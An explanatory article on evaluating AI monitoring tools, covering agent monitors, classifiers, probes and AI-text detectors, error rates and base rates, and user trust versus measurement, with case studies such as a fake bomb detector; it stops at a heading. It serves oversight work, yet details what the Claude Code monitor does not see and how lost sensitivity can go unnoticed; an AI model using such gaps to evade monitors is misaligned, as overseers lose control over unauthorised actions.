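# How to judge whether AI monitoring tools are fit for purpose

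## AI monitoring tools and the errors they make

An AI monitoring tool, or monitor, is software that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when something appears to be wrong. Software companies use monitors to check AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and send data to other services on their own. Conferences and journals use them to check submitted manuscripts, and researchers have built them for hospitals that use AI to read scans. Every monitor has a target event, which is what it is supposed to detect. A good monitor catches most target events and rarely raises an alarm without one, but a tool can do one of these well and the other badly.

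### What the tools see and what their alarms do

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The monitor is itself a language model. Before the agent takes a potentially damaging action, the monitor reads the session transcript and decides whether the user authorised that action. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent issues). Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that its arguments cannot sway the decision, and removes tool outputs because they can contain hostile instructions. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent is told and usually tries a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and refers the matter to a human. The monitor does not check file reads or edits inside the user's project folder, so its coverage (the share of relevant activity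 it examines) is partial by design.

Testing is needed to decide how much of the transcript a monitor should see. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions and answers, only its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. But when Anthropic let its own monitor also see the agent's messages and tool results, the monitor did worse on Anthropic's test set. Both findings can be right, because the two groups used different monitors to look for different things.

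A classifier on inputs and outputs is a smaller model with a narrower job, trained to sort requests and answers into permitted and restricted. Anthropic places such classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 to catch requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answers it instead. If a classifier wrongly flags a student's harmless question about viruses, the student may notice only that a weaker model has replied.

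Probes examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, rather than its text or actions. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score is high enough, the system can run a countermeasure instead of giving the normal answer. The model computes its activations anyway, so probes add little cost, and the best ones matched or beat language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Operators also combine probes with other kinds of monitor. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system from Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier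 that uses more compute and reads both sides of the conversation, so an alarm from the probe leads only to a second check.

Detectors of machine-written text work only from the finished text. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the 969 submissions to its position paper track. Pangram divides a paper into windows of text, estimates the probability that each contains machine-written text, and flags those above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 papers scored 100%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the track, without review. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) reports that they followed up with authors about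 another 13%. When a detector flags a paper, its author may lose a publication and has to contest the verdict.

The last kind of monitor looks for ordinary mistakes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models analyze the same scan, and the monitor reports how many of them agree with the main system. Low agreement is a signal for the radiologist to look more closely or ask a colleague. The target event is a wrong answer from the main system, whatever its cause. The monitor doesn't need access to that system's internals, which vendors seldom give hospitals.

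### Hits, misses and false alarms

Whatever a monitor reads, each case it judges ends in one of four ways.

| | The monitor raises an alarm | The monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Target event | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless case | False alarm | Correct silence |

Three rates can be calculated from these four counts. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of target events that the tool flags, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that Anthropic ran on its own product, in which the Claude Code monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a sensitivity of 89%.

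The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT existed, so people must have written them. Pangram labelled one abstract machine-written, a false positive rate of 0.02%.

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct (hits divided by all alarms). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that cause an alarm. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of alarms are correct, and precision can be far lower than that when harmless cases vastly outnumber target events.

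A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work raised false alarms on 0.7% of everyday coding prompts in their tests. At the same setting, it raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, which resemble attacks.

A false positive rate also depends on the unit of alarm, meaning whether alarms are counted per message, action, session or whole task. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% per action for its Claude Code monitor. It later reported that at Gusto, a company that uses the monitor, about 10% of sessions contain at least one block. Some of those blocks were surely correct, and the two figures come from different users and periods. Still, a session can hold many actions, each with its own chance of a false alarm, so a rate that looks negligible per action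 can be noticeable per session.

### Moving the threshold

Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the tool raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold lets the tool catch more target events but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. At the lowest threshold the tool flags every case, including all the harmless ones, and at the highest it flags nothing.

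The Claude Code monitor has no adjustable numerical threshold, but its two stages work much like two threshold settings. The quick first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a slower second stage, which reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

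| | False positive rate | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 ordinary actions but, as one would expect, it also increased misses. The share of dangerous actions missed more than doubled, to 17%. This figure is rough because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, of which about nine were missed.

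Whether to accept more false alarms or more missed attacks depends on how much harm each would do. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless security questions. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate because they wanted the probe almost never to interrupt ordinary users. Anthropic accepted more false alarms for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless, because it judged that a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. It again chose a wide margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, accepting that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

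A university can also set a threshold without realizing it, by deciding which of a detector's labels to treat as suspicious. The text detector GPTZero labels an essay "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives for the "AI" label. Counting "Mixed" as AI use too, and accepting lower confidence, raised the false positive rate by an order of magnitude.

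A given tool can miss less only by raising more false alarms, but a better tool can improve on both counts, and a poorly arranged one can do worse than necessary. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a separate detector for each of 23 language models and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. When an alarm from any one detector was enough to flag an abstract, the group missed only 1.4% of the newest model's texts but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human ones, because the detectors' false alarms only partly overlapped. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged 0.8% and missed 33.8% of the newest model's texts. When Nakajima and Mizuno recalibrated the 23 detectors as a group, they wrongly flagged about as many human abstracts as the single detector did and missed half as many of the newest model's texts, about one in six.

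A drop in false alarms can come from a better tool, a higher threshold, or both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted content and retrained the classifier on them, which cut Fable 5's biology alarms by about 85%. It also checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests. The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether misses rose, so a buyer given such a figure should also ask for the miss rate.

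AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common summary that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing scores in a laboratory, but an operator has to run the tool at one threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 target cases at the threshold set for it.

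### When the target event is rare

In practice, how useful the alarms are depends largely on the base rate, which is how common the target event is.

A hypothetical company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month. In 100 of them, the agent takes an unauthorised action, so the base rate is 0.01%. The other 999,900 are harmless. The company's monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so each month it catches 90 of the bad sessions and misses 10. The mix of bad and harmless sessions in the reviewers' queue depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

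| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 98.999% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | 99.899% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 99.989% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | none to count | 99.990% |

At 1%, reviewers open about 112 alarms for every real incident. At 0.1% they open 12, and at 0.01% about two. The general formula is

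precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

When bad events are rare, half the alarms are correct if the false positive rate is about equal to the sensitivity times the base rate, which for this company is 0.009%. Better sensitivity hardly improves precision. If the monitor caught all 100 bad sessions and kept its false positive rate of 1%, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%.

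The rows with a sensitivity of 90% describe three monitors of different quality, not one monitor at three thresholds. Raising a single monitor's threshold to reduce its false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would normally make it miss some of the 90 cases it had caught.

Real tools fall all along this range. Anthropic reported that its two-stage classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic. A monitor with that false positive rate would give the invented company about 500 false alarms a month alongside its 90 correct ones, a precision of 15%. Pangram's rate of 0.02% would give about 200 false alarms and a precision of 31%. Those tools judge queries and abstracts rather than agent sessions, so this only compares scale, but it shows that false alarms can outnumber correct ones even at a false positive rate most people would call excellent.

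The table's last column shows how accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool judges correctly, can mislead. Vendors like to quote it, but when bad sessions are this rare, it depends mostly on how many cases are harmless. The monitor that raises 9,999 false alarms is 99% accurate. A tool that never raises an alarm is wrong about only the 100 bad sessions, so it is 99.99% accurate. That is slightly higher than the accuracy of the best monitor in the table, which makes about 110 errors (10 misses and about 100 false alarms).

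Guan and colleagues ran into a related problem when they compared models that misbehave at different rates. In their example, sensitivity stays at 99% and the false positive rate at 1%, but precision still falls sharply as harmless cases become more common. In a test set that is half bad cases, 99 of every 100 alarms from such a monitor would be right; at the invented company, fewer than one in 100 would be. They therefore multiply sensitivity by the share of harmless cases that the tool correctly leaves alone. This score does not change with the base rate, and a tool that never raises an alarm scores zero. That makes it a fair way to compare monitors, but it is of little use for planning a review team, because the company's monitor scores 0.89 with 9,999 false alarms a month and 0.90 with about 100.

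The same arithmetic applies to the brain-scan monitor. Fang and colleagues found that when the main system reported a bleed, warnings of low agreement improved overall accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were among the patients. When the system reported no bleed, the value of a warning depended on how common bleeds were. Where they were rare, a report of no bleed was nearly always right, and the false alarms often outweighed the few errors that the warnings caught.

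## Does working well mean measured performance or the confidence of users?

Sensitivity, false positive rate and precision all compare a monitor's alarms with the true answer. An organisation can instead ask users whether they trust the tool. The two methods can give opposite results. Thai soldiers, for example, relied for years on a bomb detector that consisted of two pieces of plastic. There are still serious arguments for listening to users, and some of them hold even in that case.

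### The argument for measurement

ISO 9000, the international standard that sets the vocabulary of quality management, defines validation as confirming, through objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Verification is narrower and confirms only that the product meets its specification. A monitor can pass verification and fail validation, because it may flag everything its rules describe while the rules leave out the kind of incident its buyer fears most. Calling a monitor fit for purpose means claiming that objective evidence shows it meets the requirements of a stated use. The claim covers only that use, since a monitor that is fit for detecting deleted files may be useless for detecting leaked passwords.

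A user survey also produces objective evidence, but only of what users think. That evidence could validate a product whose stated use is to make people feel safe, but a company that buys a monitor to catch unauthorised actions needs evidence of whether it catches them.

Analytical chemists work with the same idea, because a laboratory method that doesn't measure what it is supposed to can lead someone to close a safe well or condemn a good food shipment. Their standard guide is Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (third edition, 2025). A supplement, Eurachem's *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies*, advises laboratories to write a plan before they start experiments. The plan lists the performance characteristics to study, a target value for each, the materials to analyse, the number and order of repetitions, and how the laboratory will judge whether the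 method is fit for purpose. The plan should come first because a laboratory that sets its targets after seeing the results can always choose ones it has met.

For environmental laboratories, the European *Guideline for the validation of physico-chemical analytical methods* includes selectivity, trueness and precision among the minimum requirements. Selectivity is the ability to respond only to the substance sought, and trueness is how close the average result comes to the correct value. Precision in chemistry means how closely repeated results agree, which differs from its meaning for alarms. All three are properties of the results, so a second laboratory can check them without relying on the first laboratory's confidence in its method.

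Philosophers who study artefacts (things people make for a purpose) reach a similar view. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) says an artefact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function, provided that the function is physically possible and a competent operator is trying to use the artefact in the conditions it was designed for. Brakes have malfunctioned if the driver presses the pedal and the car keeps its speed, but a car that won't start because it has no fuel hasn't malfunctioned. Similarly, a monitor that misses an attack because its operator never connected it to the agents' logs hasn't malfunctioned, even though it failed to protect the company.

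A tool can also be defective before it has failed at anything. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, distinguish having a malfunction from actually malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction even while it sits in the garage, because it would not start if someone tried. The distinction matters for monitors of rare events. A monitor that would miss every unauthorised action looks perfect in a month when no agent takes one, and its users have no reason to doubt it.

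### The argument for users

In Baker's account, people's intentions settle what the brakes are for. Those who argue for users start from this claim and ask whose intentions should count. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, discusses Alexander Graham Bell, who in one version of the story meant his telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing. Later users adopted it for talking over long distances. It would be odd to call every telephone since then a hearing aid, so it seems that users can override an inventor's intentions.

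The philosopher Beth Preston goes further, arguing that what a thing is for depends on how people have used things of its kind and why they have kept making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on her theory, users' intentions matter, but a user's private intention does not create a function. People acquire their intentions from a culture that already contains the objects. For example, someone who grows up among plates learns to want plates for food.

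Preston's view gives some support to judging monitors by the confidence of their users. Suppose a company buys a monitor to catch unauthorised actions, but its staff mostly use the logs to reconstruct what went wrong after a customer complains. A test of the alarms would measure something the staff hardly rely on. The vendor's label and even the buyer's contract can be poor guides to what a tool is for, and the obvious people to ask are those who use it every day.

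There are two further, practical arguments for relying on users' confidence. Users see the tool in real conditions for months, whereas a test lasts a few days and contains only the cases its designers thought of. Confidence also affects how well the tool works, because people don't act on alarms they don't believe, and someone planning something forbidden may give up the idea if he believes a monitor will catch him.

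To test how far use can settle what a thing is for, philosophers have applied Preston's view to what she calls phantom functions. A thing has a phantom function if people regularly make it to do something that no example of it has ever been able to do or ever will. Her examples include feng shui mirrors hung to deflect bad energy, rabbits' feet carried for luck, and bug zappers bought to get rid of mosquitoes. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, notes some evidence that zappers may even increase the number of mosquitoes nearby. A zapper resembles a bad monitor because its owner sees a steady supply of dead insects but gets no count of the mosquitoes that are left.

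These objects are a problem for theories that explain a function by past success. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, but no mirror has ever deflected bad energy. Preston dropped the requirement of success. She proposed that a thing has a function if producing the effect would help to explain why people have used and kept making such things, whether or not it ever does produce it.

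Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, objects that this criterion can't account for the normative side of functions, meaning what a thing is supposed to do. If the function is just whatever makes sense of people's behaviour, it is hard to see why a mirror that does nothing has failed. Holm also argues that the criterion conflicts with Preston's own account of how copies of a new invention get their function. Parsons, in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, defends the evolutionary theory that Preston rejected and argues that it can account for the mirrors. Koslicki thinks that both makers and users can be wrong about what they have. She suggests that if evil spirits don't exist, an amulet against them might be better classed as jewellery.

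None of these philosophers claims that an amulet works because its owner trusts it. Preston, whose theory gives users the most say, calls the amulet's function a phantom because the amulet can't perform it. So users may have a good claim to decide what a monitor is for, but nothing in the debate supports letting them decide whether it succeeds.

### Bomb detectors that could not detect bombs

The ADE 651 and the GT200 were hand-held devices that British companies sold to armies and police forces as explosives detectors. Iraqi forces used the ADE 651 at checkpoints. *R v McCormick*, a blog post on the trial of the man who sold it, quotes an October 2010 report by the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, which found that "many lives have been lost due to the wands' utter ineffectiveness." By then Britain had banned exports of the device to Iraq and Afghanistan and warned that it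 was wholly ineffective, but Iraqi forces went on using it for years.

The Thai army relied on the GT200, mostly in the southern provinces, where it was fighting an insurgency. According to Thai PBS World's *GT200*, people credited the device with finding explosives on many occasions. In late 2009 it missed a car bomb that killed one person and injured dozens, and two weeks later it failed to prevent another attack. According to Isranews' *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?*, security forces explained one miss by insisting that the attackers had driven their rigged motorcycle away and brought it back after the search. That may have been true, but if users can explain every miss this way, no amount of experience will teach them that the device doesn't work.

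The Thai government then ordered a blind trial. Testers hid an explosive in one of four boxes and operators used the GT200 to find it. Nobody present knew which box held the explosive. The prime minister announced the result on 16 February 2010, and Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) gives the score as four correct out of 20. Someone guessing would get about five right. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010) points out that the device's 20% was below the 25% expected by chance, though a gap of one find in 20 could easily be chance. Someone guessing at random would do at least as well as the GT200 in more than three-quarters of such trials.

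The Thai test's twenty attempts were too few to rule out a detector slightly better than chance. One that found the explosive 35% of the time would score four or fewer in about one such test in eight. But nobody was buying the GT200 for that level of performance, and a detector that worked even half the time would score that low in only about one test in 170.

A test in Mexico had the same result. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís (2013), in *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*, report a double-blind experiment in which certified operators searched for more than 1,600 amphetamine pills and four bullets hidden in one of eight identical boxes around a ballroom. The operators chose the right box in 3 of 20 attempts, and guessing would have given two or three successes.

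The ministry's tests did not change the minds of many GT200 users. The Thai prime minister stopped new purchases, but security officials kept the devices in service, even though troops worried that relying on the readings put them in danger, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*. The head of the Justice Ministry's forensic institute had called the GT200 "better than nothing." The Bangkok Post reported that the defence minister later argued that the opinions of the men who used it in the field should count alongside the ministry's tests. He had been responsible for buying some of the devices as air force chief of staff.

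He is arguing from experience, which is generally reasonable, and field conditions do differ from a test with four boxes. But the boxes made the task easier, because the operators knew that one of the four contained an explosive. A device that fails this test is unlikely to find explosives on a busy road.

Calling the device "better than nothing" is also too generous, because a guard who lets a car through when it gives no alarm is relying on a guess instead of a search. False alarms also did harm. Human Rights Watch reported that the security forces had used the device to detain large numbers of alleged insurgents.

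Thailand's national science agency opened some GT200 bomb detectors and found two pieces of plastic and no electronic circuits, according to The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors*. The case concerned eight devices that an armed forces security centre had bought in 2007 for 10.4 million baht, or 1.3 million each. The army later paid the same agency to examine 757 GT200s. The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022) puts the fee at 10,000 baht per device, less than 1% of what the security centre had paid for each one.

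Whether the GT200 malfunctioned in Baker's sense depends on how we describe its function. She doesn't count an amulet's failure as a malfunction, because no amulet could do what its owner wants. If the GT200's function was to find explosives, it malfunctioned, because finding explosives is physically possible and dogs can do it. If its function was to find them with a plastic handle and an aerial, it was an amulet and didn't malfunction. On Preston's view, the device was for finding bombs because soldiers used it for that, so it had a phantom function. Fitness for purpose avoids this puzzle, because the stated use was finding explosives and the evidence showed that the device couldn't do it.

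### A text detector sold as 98% accurate

The GT200 is an extreme case, since most monitors have at least some working parts. Workado's AI Content Detector used a real AI model, but the model had allegedly been trained on text unlike the text customers gave it. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and cited independent testing that found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

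According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis published with the proposed settlement, the complaint alleged that the developers had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers gave it marketing text. As a result, the complaint alleged, the model could not reach 98% accuracy for its intended purpose. One could argue that the model did not malfunction by Baker's definition, because marketing text was outside the conditions it was built for. The FTC judged the product by the use Workado sold it for, which is the right standard for a buyer.

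The 53% figure can be read in two ways. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau compared the product to a coin toss, which fits the press release's wording. The published analysis is narrower and gives 53% as the accuracy on non-academic text that an AI had generated. Read that way, the figure is a sensitivity, and it doesn't show how often the tool flagged human writing. A detector that flags 53% of machine-written texts is no better than a coin toss if it also flags 53% of human ones, but it would be quite useful if it flagged only 1% of them. Either reading contradicts a claim of 98% accuracy for all kinds of text, but a customer deciding what to do with past results would want to know which is right.

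The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by a vote of 3–0. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. This notice is useful because someone who doesn't know who wrote a text can't tell from the detector's result whether the advertised accuracy is real.

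### When confidence is evidence

Users' confidence does carry some information, and Bayes' rule shows how much. The rule tells a buyer how to update the odds that a tool works after hearing that a user trusts it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of trust if the tool works ÷ chance of trust if it is broken).

Suppose 90% of users would trust a working monitor and 80% would trust a broken one. A user's trust is then 1.125 times as likely if the monitor works (0.9 ÷ 0.8), so a buyer who thought it had a 50% chance of working should move to about 53%. One short blind trial of an explosives detector gave much stronger evidence than a user's endorsement could. The device found the explosives in four of 20 attempts, which is about 41 times as likely if it was guessing among four boxes as if it worked half the time.

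In this example, a user's distrust is stronger evidence than a user's trust. Only 10% of users would distrust a working monitor, against 20% for a broken one, so one user's distrust halves the odds that the monitor works. It would take about six users who trust the monitor to offset that. The Thai troops who complained about the GT200 therefore deserved more attention than the officers who praised it, even before anyone tested it.

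Asking more people helps less than one might hope. If 20 users formed their opinions independently and all trusted the tool, the odds that it works would rise by a factor of about ten. But colleagues who use the same tool have usually seen the same demonstration, heard the same stories and talked to each other, so their 20 opinions may provide little more evidence than one. A large survey could easily distinguish 90% trust from 80%, but nobody knows in advance how many people would trust this particular tool if it were broken.

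That number is probably high, because users see alarms but rarely see misses. At the invented company, the monitor with a 1% false positive rate gives reviewers about 10,090 alarms a month, of which 90 are correct. If an update halved its sensitivity to 45%, they would get about 10,040 alarms, of which 45 would be correct. The queue would be almost the same length, and nearly all of it would still be harmless. Anyone who noticed that reviewers were finding fewer real incidents would naturally conclude that the agents were behaving better.

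The update could even make the monitor more popular. If it also cut false alarms by half, the reviewers would have half as much work and fewer developers would complain about interruptions. Satisfaction scores would rise in a month when the company missed 55 unauthorised actions instead of 10.

Users are much better placed to notice false alarms. A developer whose coding agent is stopped in the middle of a task finds out at once and usually knows whether she authorised the action. When a text detector flags a scientist's paper, the scientist knows who wrote it, though one who used AI has a reason to deny it. The feedback can still be incomplete, as when a student's harmless biology question is sent to a weaker model.

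Users' confidence deserves more weight when they learn the true answer soon after each verdict, including when the tool raised no alarm. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. A radiologist using a monitor for AI scan-reading would be in a similar position if a second expert independently read every scan, including those where the monitor gave no warning. A long-standing user's trust is then based on something like an informal error rate. But an organisation that collects the true answers for every case can count the errors, which is more reliable than asking people to remember them.

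### What belief can do by itself

Belief in a tool can change outcomes even if the tool is poor. The US National Research Council examined this in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the machine that records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. The review distinguished the test's accuracy from its utility. Accuracy is how well the test separates liars from people who tell the truth. Utility covers any other possible benefits of a polygraph programme, such as drawing out admissions or deterring people from breaking the rules.

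The committee illustrated accuracy with an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90 and calculated the results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first threshold, about one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to rely on when screening employees for security risks, although tests about a specific incident did better than chance.

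A polygraph can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because someone who believes that the machine will expose him may confess before it has measured anything. The committee pointed to "bogus pipeline" experiments, in which researchers connect people to an inert machine and tell them it is a lie detector. People tend to admit more under those conditions. Evidence for deterrence was much weaker. The committee also warned that an agency that overrates the polygraph may relax its other precautions, which would make a spy who passes the test safer than he would have been without it.

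The bogus pipeline also offers a way to check such claims. If an inert box draws out as many admissions as a real polygraph, the admissions are a benefit of the polygraph's reputation and are not evidence that its sensors work. Medical researchers use placebos to make the same kind of comparison.

Believing that an AI is helping can have a placebo effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone. Those who believed they had help expected to do better, and afterwards they still thought they had. The puzzles aren't a monitoring task, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the study shows that using a system may not correct the expectations created by a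 description of it, which is a problem for anyone who surveys users after a pilot project.

A monitor can deter only someone who knows about it, believes it works and could choose to behave differently. It could deter an employee tempted to misuse a company's agents or a student tempted to submit a machine-written essay, but not an agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread an instruction. Deterrence may also fade quickly once people learn, from experience or the news, that the tool misses most of what it is supposed to catch.

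The most practical effect of confidence in a monitor is that reviewers are willing to act on its alarms. If the company's monitor catches 90 unauthorised actions and reviewers act on half of those alarms, they deal with 45. They would deal with as many if the monitor caught only 45 and they acted on every correct alarm. So a company can gain as much from earning its reviewers' trust as from buying a better tool, but only up to a point, because reviewers can also trust alarms too much. Confidence also doesn't help with unauthorised actions that never raise an alarm.

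### What to ask users and what to measure

Users should have a large say in what a monitor is for, and their reports are often the quickest way to find out that it interrupts harmless work. But finding out whether it catches what it is supposed to catch requires measurement.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What do people actually use the monitor for? | Interviews, surveys and usage records |
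| Does it get in the way of harmless work? | Users' complaints as an early sign, then the false positive rate |
| Do reviewers believe its alarms? | A survey, checked against what reviewers did |
| Does it discourage misuse? | The rate of misuse with and without the monitor, or with a sham one |
| How many target events does it miss? | Sensitivity, measured on cases with known answers |
| How likely is an alarm to be correct? | Precision, measured on alarms from real use |

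Deterrence counts as measured performance even though it works through employees' beliefs. A survey can measure whether employees think the monitor would catch them, but testing whether that belief changes their behavior requires a count of incidents.

A company may want a monitor partly to deter misuse or to reassure its customers. It should then state that as a separate purpose with its own test, because a monitor that does both can still miss every unauthorised action that an agent takes by mistake. Reassurance also raises a question of honesty, because customers who feel safer are assuming that the monitor works, and the company can't responsibly encourage that belief unless it has measured the error rates.

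## Stating the purpose as a requirement that a test can fail

Before a company can measure a monitor's error rates, it has to decide what counts as an error. The phrase "detects misbehaviour" is too vague for this, because it would be true of a monitor that caught one bad session in a thousand and of one that flagged every session. Almost any monitor would pass a test of that claim, so a buyer learns little from it.

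### Eight things to specify

Gao proposes that anyone who makes a claim about a monitor should first fill in an "Operational Validity Contract", which has eight fields. Gao wrote it for probes, but most of it applies to any monitor. The invented company, whose agents run 1,000,000 sessions a month, might fill it in like this.

| Field | What it settles | The company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor is supposed to detect | The agent changes, deletes or sends data without the user's permission |
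| Observability | What information a rival method may use | The user's messages and the agent's commands so far |
| Identity | Which cases are too alike to appear in both training and test | All sessions that carry out the same task |
| Timing | When the monitor gives its score | Before the command runs |
| Unit | What one alarm counts against | One session |
| Comparator | Which rival method the monitor has to beat | A list of forbidden commands |
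| Calibration | Which cases and what rule set the threshold | Last month's harmless sessions, none of them in the test |
| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms use up | Computing time, delays and at most 500 reviews a month |

The target needs the most care, because people who agree about unauthorised actions in general can disagree about particular cases. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and the server refuses the command. No data is lost, but most companies would want to know about the attempt. Guan and colleagues had this problem when their monitors flagged agents that had tried and failed to commit sabotage, and those alarms were false according to the answer key. The company should decide before the test whether failed attempts count as unauthorised actions.

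The identity field stops a monitor from passing the test by memorizing its training data. Users often give agents the same task many times, and a monitor trained on some of those sessions will easily do well on the others. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one public dataset also appeared in the training set.

Timing limits how an alarm can be used. An alarm that arrives after the agent has sent a file can help an investigation but can't stop the leak. The comparator is a rival method that shows whether the company could get the same result more cheaply. The comparison is fair only if the rival method has the same information at the same moment, so observability has its own field.

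If the company changes any entry, it is making a different claim. The old test result still applies only if the company has reason to think the change makes no difference.

### Three levels of claim

Gao also distinguishes three claims that a developer might make about a monitor, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the signal is present, which Gao calls representation accessibility. To support it, researchers only need to finalize a probe during development and show that it has a high AUROC on new data, meaning that it tends to score bad cases above harmless ones. Many buyers get no other evidence from a vendor.

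A stronger claim is that the monitor adds predictive value. To support this claim, the monitor has to outperform a competitive alternative that is given the same information at the same time, and by more than chance would explain. Gao calls this *restricted* predictive value because it holds only relative to the chosen alternative. A language model computes its activations from its input text, so an ideal reader of that text could do at least as well as any probe. A probe that outperforms a text-based monitor therefore uses the available information better than that monitor does, but it doesn't necessarily detect anything that is absent from the text.

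The strongest claim, alarm-policy validity, is that an operator can rely on the monitor's alarms at a particular threshold. It requires all of the following:

- a rule for turning many scores into one alarm per unit
- a threshold fixed on separate cases before the test
- enough target events in the test, with the minimum number set in advance
- measured error rates within limits set in advance
- a check that the cases used to set the threshold resemble those in the test
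- a statement of what the costs are.

Gao required a sensitivity of at least 80% but didn't present that figure as right for everyone. Sensitivity was below 80% for all four monitoring problems in the study.

A developer can't move up a level by changing the target after seeing the results. If the company's monitor missed most unauthorised deletions but was good at spotting unusual commands, "detects unusual commands" would be a new claim that needs its own test.

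Even alarm-policy validity doesn't show that acting on the alarms helps. Gao treats that as a separate question and cites research in which a tool predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but could make the agents less successful when the system intervened on its warnings.

The contract doesn't specify how good the numbers have to be. A company could fill in all eight fields and still ask for a sensitivity of only 5%. The company first has to know which quantities need limits, then get those limits from somewhere else.

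### Per step or per session

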